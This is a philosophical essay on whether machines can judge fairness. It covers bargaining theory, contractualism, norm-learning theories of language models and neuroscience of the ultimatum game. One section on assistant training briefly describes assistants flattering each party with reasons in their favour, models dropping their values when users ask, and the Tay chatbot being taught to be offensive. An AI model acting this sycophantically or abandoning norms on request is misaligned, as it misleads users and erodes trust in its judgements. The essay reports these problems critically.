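1. Agents who can gain by cooperating, but whose interests differ, need terms that all of them could accept.
2. To judge a division fair or unfair is to be in a state that tracks whether it meets such terms, and that guides what one offers, accepts and objects to.
3. Any material that can support the right pattern of causes and effects can support such a state.
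4. A machine can support that pattern.

Conclusion: a machine can judge fairness.

A state tracks acceptable terms only if it changes when they change, and because they change. The short program that rejects every offer below 3.33 out of ten doesn't track them, since it gives the same answer even when given the information that the proposer did nine tenths of the work. Under functionalism, a machine that judges fairness as humans do must therefore be sensitive to the same things and, to some degree, use a similar process, but its ability need not have the same origin.

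The third premise fits how people already treat one another. Suppose a colleague complains when she gets every weekend shift, stops when she learns that weekends pay double, and complains again when someone else gets the weekends without the extra pay. We conclude that she cares about fair shifts without examining her neurons. Even if a surgeon found something other than neurons in her skull, it would be odd to decide that she had never thought the rota unfair. The second premise is easier to doubt, because it is a claim about what fairness judgements are for.

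### An agent that puts a value on fairness

The philosopher Julia Haas has proposed using reinforcement learning to build moral agents. Her setting is a "moral gridworld", a simple simulated environment. In her main example, an agent learns to trade profit against fair dealing in an ultimatum game. Haas wants to solve what she calls the translation problem, which is how to put what we know about human norms and values into a form that machines can use. She argues in *Passing the Moral Turing Test* that the principles of reinforcement learning can help explain human moral thinking, and that the resulting psychology can then guide the design of machines. (To pass the test in the title, a machine has to answer moral questions in a way that people can't tell from a human's.)

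A simple version of the trade-off could subtract Fehr and Schmidt's deduction for being ahead from the agent's reward. Like the dictators in their model, an agent dividing ten dollars would learn to split the money evenly if β, the weight on that deduction, was above one half. If β was below one half, the agent would learn to take more, until the risk of rejection outweighed the gain.

In this version the designer supplies both the value of β and the idea that five dollars each is fair. The agent learns how to act on them but, like the formula, ignores who did the work. Haas uses human behaviour in the ultimatum game as a benchmark and doesn't claim to have explained what makes a share fair. She accepts that the game may track fairness without explaining how it works. Her theoretical proposal shows how a machine could value fairness separately from money, but not how it would recognise a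 fair share when circumstances change.

### The agreement that bargainers would reach

Contractualists in moral philosophy hold that an act or rule is right if the people it affects would agree to it under suitable conditions. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues turn this into a psychological theory. They argue that many of our moral judgements approximate the agreement that rational bargainers would reach, and that we use shortcuts because real bargaining takes too much time and effort.

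They use the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, to represent the ideal agreement between two people with something to divide. This solution is the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains, where each person's gain is what they get beyond their outside option.

Suppose two people can produce 100 together. If they fail to agree, the first can get 30 elsewhere and the second can get 10. If the first receives x, she gains x − 30. The second receives 100 − x and gains 90 − x, so the product is

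(x − 30)(90 − x)

The product of their gains is zero when x is 30, because she gains nothing, and when x is 90, because he gains nothing. It is largest halfway between, at x = 60. She gets 60 and he gets 40, so each gains 30 and the product is 900. An even split would give them gains of 20 and 40 and a product of 800. When money is worth the same to people however much they have, a quicker way to find the answer is to give each person their outside option and divide the remainder equally. Binmore's rule recommends the same division if both people have equal weight.

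Maximising the sum of gains can give a different result. In an example from Levine and colleagues, two people divide ten tokens, each worth one dollar to the first person and two dollars to the second. The sum is largest if the second person takes all ten, but the first would not agree to that. The product of their gains is largest when they take five each. Doubling the value of the tokens to one person doubles the product for every possible split, so the same split still has the largest product. A machine could therefore find the Nash solution without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's.

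Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to divide resources chose something close to the Nash solution and considered it fair. Real bargaining often involves more people, takes time and can end in broken promises, so they treat the Nash solution as an illustration of the ideal and don't expect it to fit every case.

### Shortcuts to an agreement

The theory allows two kinds of saving. People can save on the process of agreeing by imagining a negotiation, or by reusing the result of an earlier one. They can also save by settling terms that cover many cases, either by fixing how much weight each person's welfare gets or by adopting a rule about what to do. Combining these gives nine methods:

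| What the agreement covers | Real negotiation | Imagined negotiation | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Two friends discuss how to split a taxi fare | "Would she let me take a snack from her desk?" | A teacher ignored lateness on Monday, so a student expects the same on Tuesday |
| The weight of each person's welfare | A health agency debates how to weigh patients' interests | "Will he think I care too little about him?" | Parents who have agreed to treat their children equally cut a cake to suit all of them |
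| A rule for many cases | Fishermen agree on limits to their catch | "What if everybody did that?" | People queue for coffee |

The methods that take the least effort are towards the bottom right, and the most accurate are towards the top left. Levine and colleagues expect people to use the methods that take more effort when a situation is unusual, when a lot is at stake, or when someone thinks they would do better by reopening an agreement.

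Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should use the same range of methods. In their formula, a system chooses the method with the highest value of

expected product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method

In the example with 100 to divide, suppose we subtract 5 from the product for applying a rule of even splits, 40 for imagining a negotiation, and 200 for holding one. The rule yields 800 − 5 = 795. If the imagined negotiation leads to a split of 58 and 42, the product is 28 × 32 = 896, which leaves 896 − 40 = 856. A real negotiation reaches the ideal 900 but leaves only 900 − 200 = 700, so imagining the negotiation gives the best result.

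If the sum and both outside options were ten times smaller and the costs stayed the same, the three products would fall to 8, 8.96 and 9, and only the rule would still be worth using. These costs are invented, and real ones would be hard to put into the formula, because multiplying two gains in dollars doesn't give an amount in dollars. The paper presents the formula as one of several ways to make the idea precise.

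If imagining the smaller negotiation took a computer 1 unit of effort instead of 40, it would do that rather than apply the rule. It would arrive at 5.8 and 4.2, while a person who used the rule would choose 5 and 5. They would be trying to solve the same problem but would reach different verdicts because thinking takes them different amounts of effort. In *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, Kardos doubts that computing capacity alone determines which method people use. If he is right, even a machine with human limits on its computation might not follow rules where people do.

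Kardos's article is one of 27 commentaries on the theory that appeared in June 2026. In another, Kartik Chandra and Max Kleiman-Weiner ask how a mind could represent a contract, and suggest something like a computer program built from reusable clauses. Ordinary programs can be too rigid. "Smart contracts", which express legal agreements in code, are notorious for failing when something unexpected happens. Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner therefore favour programs that reason with probabilities, so that I might borrow your ladder if I am confident enough that you would agree. They don't show that people have such programs in their heads, but if people do, a computer could run them too, which would support the third premise of the functionalist argument.

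### Experiments on virtual bargaining

*Virtual bargaining* means working out what people would agree to without asking them. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people use it to decide when someone may break a rule. Participants read about a man named Hank. A rich stranger offers him money to alter his neighbour's property without the neighbour's permission.

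In the first study, 300 participants read about offers that ranged from $100 to $1 million. Another 60 read a version in which the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son. Each participant judged ten acts, from painting the neighbour's mailbox blue to demolishing his house. A separate group of 100 people estimated how much money the owner would want in exchange for agreeing to each act. Participants approved more often when the stranger offered more money, and less often when the act called for more compensation. Neither result would be expected if participants were applying a strict rule against interfering with other people's property.

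Both results would also make sense if participants only wanted to maximise total welfare, so the researchers asked how much Hank should give his neighbour. Many participants chose half the money. When the offer was large, many of the other answers were higher when the damage required more compensation. The neighbour might agree to either payment, but someone who only wanted to maximise total welfare would have no reason to link the payment to the damage.

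A second study tested two other explanations. Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger called Steve, and he had also read about Carol, whose house someone had repainted by mistake. If participants wanted the money to do the most good, they should have told Hank to give it to charity, but only 1.8% did. If they wanted him to help people with unwanted paint, Steve and Carol had equal claims. But 42.3% said Hank should accept and give money only to Steve, whose agreement he needed, and nobody said he should give it only to Carol.

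The third study makes it less likely that these answers come from a simple rule, such as "pay for what you damage and share what you gain from it". Some participants read that the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree, and others that he was unreasonable and would probably refuse even if the deal left him better off. A first version with 145 participants was inconclusive, but in a repeat with 582, participants were clearly more likely to tell Hank to accept and share the money if the neighbour was reasonable. The neighbour's temperament greatly affects whether he would agree, but it is irrelevant under the simple rule.

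Virtual bargaining still doesn't explain everyone's answers. In the first study, 59.7% of participants judged every act they saw impermissible, and in the second, 41.7% said that Hank should refuse. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of these people may have imagined an outraged neighbour or placed a high value on keeping rules in general, but the simpler explanation is that many just followed the rule. The experiments also measured people's answers, not the thinking behind them. They do show that many people are sensitive to what a particular person would accept, as the functionalist asks a machine to be.

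### When a strong outside option looks unfair

The Nash solution gives the first person 60 because she could get 30 elsewhere, even if both people work equally hard. Many of us would say that 50 each is fair and that her other offers are irrelevant. The result looks worse when the person in the weaker position is also poor. Suppose a factory owner and a worker can produce 100 together. The owner could hire someone else and keep 80, while the worker has no other job. The solution splits the remaining 20 equally, so the owner gets 90 and the worker gets 10.

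Poverty can reduce the worker's share even if neither he nor the owner has an outside option. Suppose the first few dollars matter most to him, so that x dollars bring him a benefit of √x, while the owner's benefit is the amount she keeps. The product of their benefits, √x(100 − x), is largest when x is about 33, so he gets a third.

Levine and colleagues accept that the Nash solution favours the stronger party in such cases and that many people find this wrong. They reply that many people also find the opposite view convincing, that any arrangement is acceptable if everyone freely agrees to it. They add that studies that find a preference for equality usually involve recipients who are alike in effort, ability and what they deserve, and that bargaining theory predicts equal shares for people in the same position. Both points are reasonable, but they don't explain why the worker's wage seems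 unfair to so many people.

Their more promising reply is that people can bargain over general rules instead of individual cases. Someone who expects to be sometimes in a strong position and sometimes in a weak one, like Binmore's foragers, may prefer a rule of equal shares. In the first example, a person with an even chance of being in either position would get 60 or 40 under the Nash solution and 50 for certain under the equal rule. Both rules average 50, so she will choose equality if she dislikes risk.

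This works only if the rule applies to every worker the owner might hire, because then she would get 50 whomever she hired and have no reason to look elsewhere. If it applied only to this worker, she would hire somebody else and keep her 80.

Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, also favour a modified version of the theory centred on impartial deliberation, which they suggest could identify principles for AI systems and guide their moral reasoning. I think contractualists are right to move in this direction, but "what bargainers would agree to" is then no longer a single standard. The worker gets 10 if the bargainers know their positions and may get 50 if they don't. Anyone building a machine to judge fairness would have to choose between these versions, and the Nash formula cannot settle that choice.

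A functionalist can accept either version, since both describe terms that cooperators could accept. Judgements about those who cannot bargain are a more serious problem for the second premise. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory has difficulty explaining many ordinary moral judgements, including those about future people and animals. Someone may think it unfair to empty a fishery before our great-grandchildren are born, although they can neither offer us anything nor refuse our terms. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, contrast contractualism with a consequentialist view that morality's function is to bring about good outcomes overall. If fairness judgements have more than one function, a machine that judged fairness only by whether cooperators could accept the terms would make only some of the judgements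 that people make.

Effective contracts also depend on finding reliable partners, as Kuhlmeier and Dunfield point out in *The third axis* and as partner-choice models would predict. A machine might work out excellent terms but agree to them with someone who will break them.

### Whether a machine needs our evolutionary history

Some philosophers would object even if a machine could do everything on the functionalist's list. On the historical account of function, which Ruth Millikan has done much to develop, the heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not their function because it did not help animals survive. If human fairness judgements have the function of securing cooperation because they secured it for our ancestors, a machine without those ancestors would lack that function, however closely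 its answers matched ours.

The historical account is attractive because it explains how something can go wrong. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, so it is failing at its function. Judgements also need a standard of success, because they can be mistaken. If a machine calls an equal division between equal partners "unfair", we want to be able to say that it made a mistake, rather than that it merely produced an unusual word.

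But "function" can also mean the part that something plays in a system now. Robert Cummins defended an account of this kind in the 1970s. On his account, the heart's function is what it contributes to the circulation of blood, and we can identify that without knowing anything about evolution. History helps explain why people have a capacity for judging fairness, but to find out whether a machine has a similar capacity, we need to know the present causal role of its assessments, meaning what they respond to and what they lead it to do.

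Levine and colleagues make a related distinction between the function of morality and the mental processes that produce moral judgements today. They leave slow, "blind" evolution out of their account of those processes because people can work out what to do in entirely new circumstances, such as deciding whether to paint a neighbour's house blue for a million dollars.

A defender of the historical account could reply that evolution gave us a general capacity for judging fairness, and that our judgements about new cases inherit its function. But then it is hard to see why only biological evolution should count, since training also keeps the versions of a system that did well and discards others. A trained machine therefore has its own history of selection, which might give it a different function from ours. Suppose developers reward one system for proposing terms that both sides go on to keep,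 and another for answers that human raters like. On the historical account, the first system's function is to find workable terms and the second's is to please raters, even if they have given the same answers in every test.

The causal-role account needs another source for its standard of error. A functionalist can take the standard from the problem of cooperation and say that a system is mistaken when it approves terms that one of the parties could not reasonably accept. This works for a machine with any history, but it depends on the second premise, so any difficulties that premise has with future generations and animals also apply here.

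Philosophers often test the historical account with an imaginary case in which lightning in a swamp happens to assemble an exact physical copy of a living person. The copy would reject an offer of two dollars out of ten, explain why, and change its mind on learning that the proposer had done most of the work. But it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on a strict historical account its states have no functions and it may not be judging anything. Some philosophers accept that conclusion. I find it much more plausible that the copy judges fairness as well as the original does.

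How a system learned to judge fairness is still useful evidence of how it will behave. A system that learned to please raters may approve an unfair division when its raters benefit from it, while one that learned to find lasting terms of cooperation has more reason to consider the person who loses.

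## The view that machines can learn fairness from human language and norms

Bargaining theories relate fair shares to outside options and contributions, but much of what people call fair depends on local custom. Friends in a pub take turns to buy rounds, even if one of them drinks slowly. Colleagues at a restaurant may split the bill equally or each pay for what they ate, and a newcomer who guesses wrong seems mean or fussy. People also seem to want different things from algorithms in different settings. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews experiments in which people wanted university admissions algorithms to admit every demographic group at a similar rate, but wanted loan algorithms to favour the applicants most likely to repay. The experiments used different methods, which may explain some of the difference.

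People have to learn fairness norms such as who buys the next round. Children hear "she had the first turn" and "you didn't help tidy up", and they see who gets told off. New employees learn how an office shares out holidays by watching others and making mistakes. People have also described an enormous number of such episodes in novels, advice columns, court judgments and online arguments about housemates. Language models train on this record, and people then correct their answers. If a newcomer can learn a group's fairness norms from examples and correction, a machine with far more examples should be able to learn them too. How much of human fairness is learned and how much is inherited is disputed, but the argument requires only that learned norms settle most particular cases.

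### Behaviour as the completion of a pattern

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general theory of social behaviour in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They model people as if each had a language model in their brain. In their model, a person's situation and relevant memories form an unfinished text, and the person's behaviour is a likely way of continuing it.

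Here z stands for everything a person currently has in mind. The network assigns a probability, p(a | z), to each possible action a, and the person's action is a draw from these probabilities. Before acting, people can add to z by answering questions. The most important questions, in order, are what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" People can also list their options and pick the one with the best expected consequences, but on this theory they learn that procedure too, and use it where their community expects it.

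A convention is a pattern that people repeat because others have done so before. Leibo and colleagues make this exact by imagining that a fraction f of someone's memories of people answering the phone with "hello" become memories of them saying "ahoy". If the person follows a convention, the probability that they say "ahoy" rises with f. Norms also need sanctions. Behaviour is normative when people across a society, most of them strangers to one another, conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative.

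Leibo and colleagues think their theory is simpler than models like Fehr and Schmidt's because nobody has to specify an α or a β in advance. A preference for equal shares would come from what someone had seen and remembered. But a trained network contains billions of adjustable numbers, and a theory in which the network can complete any pattern is hard to prove wrong. Once α is set, Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts the smallest offer a responder will accept, whereas pattern completion predicts no threshold until someone specifies what the network has learned. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach explains less about where culture first came from, so it cannot replace the evolutionary models.

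### What onlookers learn from a sanction

In most evolutionary models of punishment, sanctions work by making cheats worse off. Leibo and colleagues, who count both approval and disapproval as sanctions, emphasise what everyone else learns from them. Suppose you tell a friend that the prime minister has behaved disgracefully. The prime minister doesn't hear you and loses nothing, but your friend learns something about how people expect prime ministers to behave, and may criticise or vote accordingly. In the theory's terms, your remark becomes part of your friend's z and makes some continuations less likely.

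In this theory, a sanction is a word, a look or a refusal that people must first learn to recognise, unlike the numerical reward that designers set for a reinforcement learning agent. An earlier version of the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada. She misunderstood repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to give stronger and stronger ones before she understood.

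Onlookers must also work out what a sanction is for. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd told Turkana people in Kenya about a warrior who failed to contribute in a raid. Participants were more willing to endorse penalties, such as refusing to lend him an animal, if he was a coward than if he was unskilled. Someone who noticed only that unhelpful warriors got into trouble would miss that the reason for their failure matters.

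If onlookers can learn in this way, a language model could learn fairness norms from sanctions aimed at other people before anyone had corrected its own answers, because human text contains a vast number of reports of people praising and blaming one another. But the examples don't show that reward is unimportant in people. Your friend may avoid the prime minister's conduct because she expects to be criticised for it herself. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives matter and that reward-based theories could describe the same events, so they argue mainly that their own account is simpler. They conjecture that established norms persist and that newcomers adopt them.

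Their theory also treats part of fairness as separate from norms. The 2024 paper lists inequity aversion, in Fehr and Schmidt's sense, among the feelings that govern personal relationships, along with revenge and anger at being shortchanged, and notes that such behaviour is not unique to humans. This classification is odd, since Fehr and Schmidt were explaining experiments with anonymous strangers. If it is right, though, the argument that machines can learn fairness applies better to rules about shares than to resentment at receiving a small share.

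### One unfair division, step by step

Leibo and colleagues illustrate their theory with a woman choosing between an apple and a banana, but the same steps can apply to an unfair division. Suppose Tom and Dana, who have just met, clear a garden for $100. Dana works for six hours and Tom for two. The client pays Tom, who keeps $80 and gives Dana $20. Dana tells her neighbour Priya.

| Step | What it adds to Priya's thoughts |
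|---|---|
| Hearing the story | Tom did a quarter of the work and kept $80 of the $100 |
| Remembering similar cases | A builder once underpaid his helper, and the whole street called him a crook |
| "What kind of situation is this?" | Paid work between strangers |
| "What kind of person am I?" | A neighbour Dana trusts |
| "What does someone like me say here?" | "That's unfair. You did most of the work." |

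Priya's answer is itself a sanction, and anyone who overhears it has one more precedent for the next such case.

A different detail at any step could change the verdict. If Tom and Dana were siblings helping their mother, Priya might think that counting hours was petty. If Tom had supplied an expensive truck, she might remember cases in which people paid for equipment. She may also remember a rule she can state, such as "people should be paid for the hours they work", which Leibo and colleagues call an explicit norm. With enough repetition, the pattern becomes part of the network itself, as an implicit norm, and Priya answers at once but may struggle to say why. Leibo and colleagues argue that implicit norms usually win when the two conflict, because people can talk themselves out of a rule more easily than out of a habit. In a language model, an instruction in the prompt is an explicit norm,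 while implicit norms are stored in the numbers that training has adjusted.

Suppose that in Priya's town whoever finds a job always keeps four fifths of the money, and people laugh at anyone who objects. The theory predicts that she will probably tell Dana that this is how things work. Leibo and colleagues say that norms need not be fair or efficient. Yet people sometimes condemn customs that everyone around them follows. A defender of the theory can reply that people belong to several groups, so Priya might bring a different rule from her trade union, and that a language model's training text covers many more groups than she has read about. This explains how someone could criticise the custom, but not whether the criticism is correct.

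To match people in how they judge, a machine would also need to reach its verdict the way Priya does. Leibo and colleagues cite studies in which language models predict activity in people's brains as they follow speech. Those studies are about understanding language, so they are only weak evidence that machines judge shares the way people do.

### What models have learned about everyday norms

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models had learned about ordinary manners. In the study, 555 Americans each rated 50 of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models estimated the average rating for each scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were.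 Three other models did better than 96% to 99% of participants.

This is good evidence that models can learn a lot about social norms from text. But the comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average opinion while people gave their own. Someone who likes hearing strangers sing on the bus will give an answer far from the average even if she knows most people disagree. None of the scenarios involved dividing anything, and Strimling and colleagues themselves distinguish this kind of prediction from human-like understanding.

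### What training as an assistant changes

A network trained only on text can continue either Priya's complaint or Tom's excuses. Training as an assistant gives it the more stable role of someone who answers questions and gives reasons. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly. The score corrects the model's own answers, so it is closer to a reward than to an overheard sanction.

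Leibo and colleagues point out that the raters may act less like voters than like jurors, applying rules they have been given more than their own sense of fairness. A company can tell raters which kinds of answer to prefer, and its instructions may reflect what it wants from a product more than what the public thinks.

Rewarding helpfulness can make a system too agreeable. If Tom asks whether his split was fair, the system may offer reasons in his favour, then offer Dana reasons in hers when she asks. Caution can instead make a system bland. Leibo and colleagues argue that developers make chatbots this way to avoid giving offence, because chatbots have little information about who is asking or why. Developers also train them to stay neutral on controversial subjects, and this neutrality can spread to related ones. An assistant might then say that Tom and Dana both have a point when nearly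 everyone Dana knows would say that Tom had cheated her.

On questions that divide people, training can also exaggerate the majority view. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that the usual method in effect raises the raters' preferences to a high power, such as the 10th or 100th. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that divides pay by hours and 40% prefer one that divides it equally. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before this training, and the power is 10, the probability that it now recommends division by hours is

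0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.98

A modest majority has become near-unanimity. The calculation describes training carried to its mathematical optimum, so real systems may be less extreme.

The raters don't represent humanity as a whole either. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of this kind of training, reports that there are around a thousand of them, mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found them unrepresentative of the public, and of groups such as widowed people and those aged 65 and over. Those models are several generations old, but an assistant's judgment about Tom is still poor evidence of what most people would say.

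Leibo and colleagues would prefer communities to adapt their own systems, which would keep learning from how members praise and criticise one another. That would be closer to how a newcomer learns, but newcomers can learn from the wrong people, so a system would also have to judge whose praise and criticism to trust. When Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay in 2016, a group of users deliberately taught it to be offensive.

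### Describing a norm without holding it

A language model might know human fairness norms without holding them, just as an anthropologist may know that a village leaves sons twice as much as daughters without believing that it should. Leibo and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that users can often get a model to drop its values simply by asking.

Their theory suggests a reply. They model a person called Alice as an actor playing the role of Alice, so playing a role doesn't by itself distinguish a machine from us. People also follow different norms as parents, judges and friends. If holding a norm means that it guides what someone does and what they condemn in others, a machine could hold one too, especially if training had built the norm into its network.

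But Alice can't change character whenever a stranger asks. She keeps her memories and her friends, and if she praises fair pay on Monday and cheats a helper on Tuesday, people will doubt that she ever cared about it. A model that abandons a norm on request holds it weakly at best. The reply shows that a system trained on text could hold a norm, but we would have to look at how a particular system behaves to know whether it does. Suppose an assistant condemns Tom's split, and another user asks it to draft an offer to a helper who did three quarters of the work. If it proposes 20% without comment, its verdict on Tom was little more than a description of what people say. If it proposes about 75%, or warns that the helper will feel cheated, the norm is affecting what it does.

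### Repeating the published experiments

The human text that models learn from also includes research on fairness. Many papers and textbooks report that people offer about 40% on average in the ultimatum game, so a model that offers 40% may be repeating that figure without judging whether the offer is fair.

Many human participants are economics or business students, who may also have read about these games, and according to the argument from norms, newcomers do learn from other people's reports. But this reply is not enough, because a student who memorised the average offer and wrote it down would tell us nothing about her sense of fairness. We would want to ask her about something she hadn't studied.

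Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the results on everyday manners. Americans rated waving to a friend in one's own room 7.72 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 3.02. A model that had memorised the ratings would probably not have missed by so much. In tests of fairness, researchers can also change the sums, roles and rules so that a memorised answer no longer fits.

Leibo and colleagues' definition of a convention suggests another check, although they don't use it for this purpose. A researcher could give a model ten invented reports from an unfamiliar town and vary how many describe people condemning anyone who keeps more than half. If the model judges an 80–20 split steadily more harshly as that number rises, it is not just repeating a published average. It could still be copying whatever the prompt contains, so the researcher should also include reports unrelated to sharing,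 such as people condemning anyone who wears a hat indoors, and check that these don't change its verdict.

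## The view that fairness judgement needs feeling, stakes and accountability

Some philosophers accept that machines can sort divisions into fair and unfair, but think a language model could give the expected verdict in every invented case without judging anything to be unfair. Suppose Dana tells a friend that Tom kept $80 of the $100 they earned, and the friend says "yes, that's unfair" in the tone of someone confirming a train time. Dana may feel that her friend hasn't taken in what happened to her. Sceptics disagree about what is missing, which could be feelings, needs of one's own, or a place in a community whose members answer to one another. Someone could accept the argument for any one of these and reject the others.

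### Resentment and moral zombies

P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) is the classic source for the argument from feeling. Strawson pointed out that if someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference that others show us, and indignation is the same response on another's behalf. We can also take a detached view of a person, as someone to manage or treat, and then resentment fades. Applied to fairness, the argument is that thinking a share unfair partly means resenting it or feeling indignant for whoever received it. A system that could take only the detached view might predict every complaint about unfairness without feeling that anything was unfair.

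Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes a related argument about algorithms. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and insult people as we do, without ever feeling empathy, guilt or shame. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform. Her argument against treating either as a moral agent is roughly this:

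1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons, which requires valuing something.
2. Nothing can value anything unless it can feel, at a minimum, pleasure and pain.
3. Algorithms, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing.

Conclusion: algorithms are not moral agents.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that her pain was its reason for moving if it has never felt pain itself. When people consider hurting someone, they remember what being hurt is like, and the memory discourages them. A system without feelings has at most a list of "values" with a number beside each. On this view, a reinforcement learning agent with β set to 0.6 has only a number and lacks the concern a person would have.

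Véliz allows that we can sympathise with kinds of pain we haven't felt, as someone who has never given birth can with a woman in labour. But this leaves it unclear how much experience a judge of fairness needs. Many unfair divisions hurt nobody very much. Dana, for example, may be rich enough not to miss the money. To understand her complaint, her friend mainly has to know who worked for how long and what they could reasonably expect. Véliz could answer that the friend must have minded something at least once to know what a complaint is.

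Some of her supporting points fit older systems better than current ones. She writes that people can programme an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. That is true of the chess programs and hiring filters she discusses, but a user who tells a language model that Dana did three quarters of the work may well change its verdict without reprogramming it. She also argues that instructions are poor substitutes for moral reasons, since a rule against making people cry would forbid vaccinating children. This objection applies less directly to language models, which learn mostly from examples. Neither point undermines her main claim, because she thinks that even a perfect behavioural copy of a person would not be a moral agent if it felt nothing.

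### What the brain studies separate

If judging a share unfair is partly resenting it, people should show signs of emotion when they receive unfair offers. Sanfey (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned 19 people while they accepted or rejected offered shares of ten dollars. They believed that ten offers came from people they had just met and ten from a computer. Unfair offers raised activity in the anterior insula, a region that also responds to pain, hunger and disgust, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with keeping to a goal. The insula responded more strongly to offers of one dollar than to offers of two, to low offers from a person than to those from a computer, and to low offers that participants went on to reject than to those they accepted.

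These results fit the argument from feeling, but activity in a region that responds to hunger as well as insults is not enough to show that someone feels resentment. Stanley, Dwamena and colleagues (2026), in *Betrayal and unfairness are linked through insula-valuation network dynamics*, scanned 132 adults who played both the ultimatum game and a game of trust. Betrayal and unfair offers activated overlapping parts of the left insula, but people who responded strongly to one did not tend to respond strongly to the other. We would expect them to if the region simply registered how much a person resents bad treatment. *Lesion evidence for a causal role of the insula* uses evidence from people with brain damage to argue that the insula helps to cause aversion to inequity, a causal claim that scans alone cannot support.

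In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006) applied magnetic pulses for 15 minutes to suppress activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the right side in 19 people and on the left in 17. Another 16 received a sham treatment. Everyone then accepted or rejected offers of 10, 8, 6 or 4 Swiss francs out of 20. Suppressing the region should produce more rejections if it restrains an urge to reject insulting offers, and fewer if it restrains the urge to take the money.

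People accepted the lowest offer 9.3% of the time after the sham treatment, 14.7% after stimulation of the left side and 44.7% after stimulation of the right. Those with the right side suppressed also accepted low offers almost as quickly as fair ones, as if they felt little conflict. Yet all three groups rated the lowest offer about equally unfair on a seven-point scale.

Those ratings leave some doubt because participants gave them after playing all twenty games, when the region may have been recovering. This kind of suppression continues after the stimulation ends for about half as long as the stimulation lasted, here seven or eight minutes. Speitel, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas (2019), in *Functions of the right DLPFC and right TPJ in proposers and responders*, largely removed this doubt by applying a weak electric current to the same region and asking for ratings while it was still on.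 Participants who received the suppressing current accepted 5.7 of ten offers on average, against 4.2 after a sham treatment, and again the current did not affect how fair they thought the offers were.

Another experiment suggests the opposite effect on behaviour. *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that people paid slightly more to punish unfair divisions after stimulation of the right side (1.30 units against 1.14), although the difference was clear only once the researchers accounted for participants' empathy scores. The region's effect on costly punishment may therefore depend on the game and the person.

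A sedative can also make people reject fewer unfair offers without much changing how fair they rate them. In *Limbic Justice*, Gospic, Mohlin and colleagues (2011) gave 18 people oxazepam and 17 a placebo. The drug group rejected 19.0% of unfair offers and the placebo group 37.6%, but the two groups gave similar fairness ratings. The drug also reduced the response to unfair offers in the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fast emotional reactions. The groups were small, and the difference in rejections was only borderline significant after the researchers adjusted for sex.

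So researchers can change how people respond to an unfair offer without changing whether they call it unfair. This refutes the view that judging an offer unfair is simply having an urge that leads someone to reject it. It is much weaker evidence against Strawson's view, because people can accept an offer they resent. None of these experiments removed the resentment and then checked whether people still judged the offer unfair. The sedative experiment came closest, but the drug left the insula's response unchanged, and the participants may have felt as offended as ever.

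Anger also predicts rejection poorly. In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* found that people rarely rejected offers under these rules, although they reported more anger than in the ultimatum game. They frowned at unfair offers, but frowning did not predict rejection. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* also found fewer rejections in the impunity game, though the insula was still active when people received and rejected unfair offers. People seem to reject offers partly for what rejection achieves, not only to vent their feelings.

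An experiment in which people decided for somebody else poses a bigger problem for the argument that fairness judgement needs feeling. In *Are irrational reactions to unfairness truly emotionally-driven?*, Civai, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2009) asked participants to respond to some offers for themselves and some for a third party. Participants rejected unfair offers in both roles, and *Rejecting unfairness*, a later review, reports that the rejection rates did not differ. But emotional arousal, measured by skin conductance, rose only when people rejected offers made to themselves.

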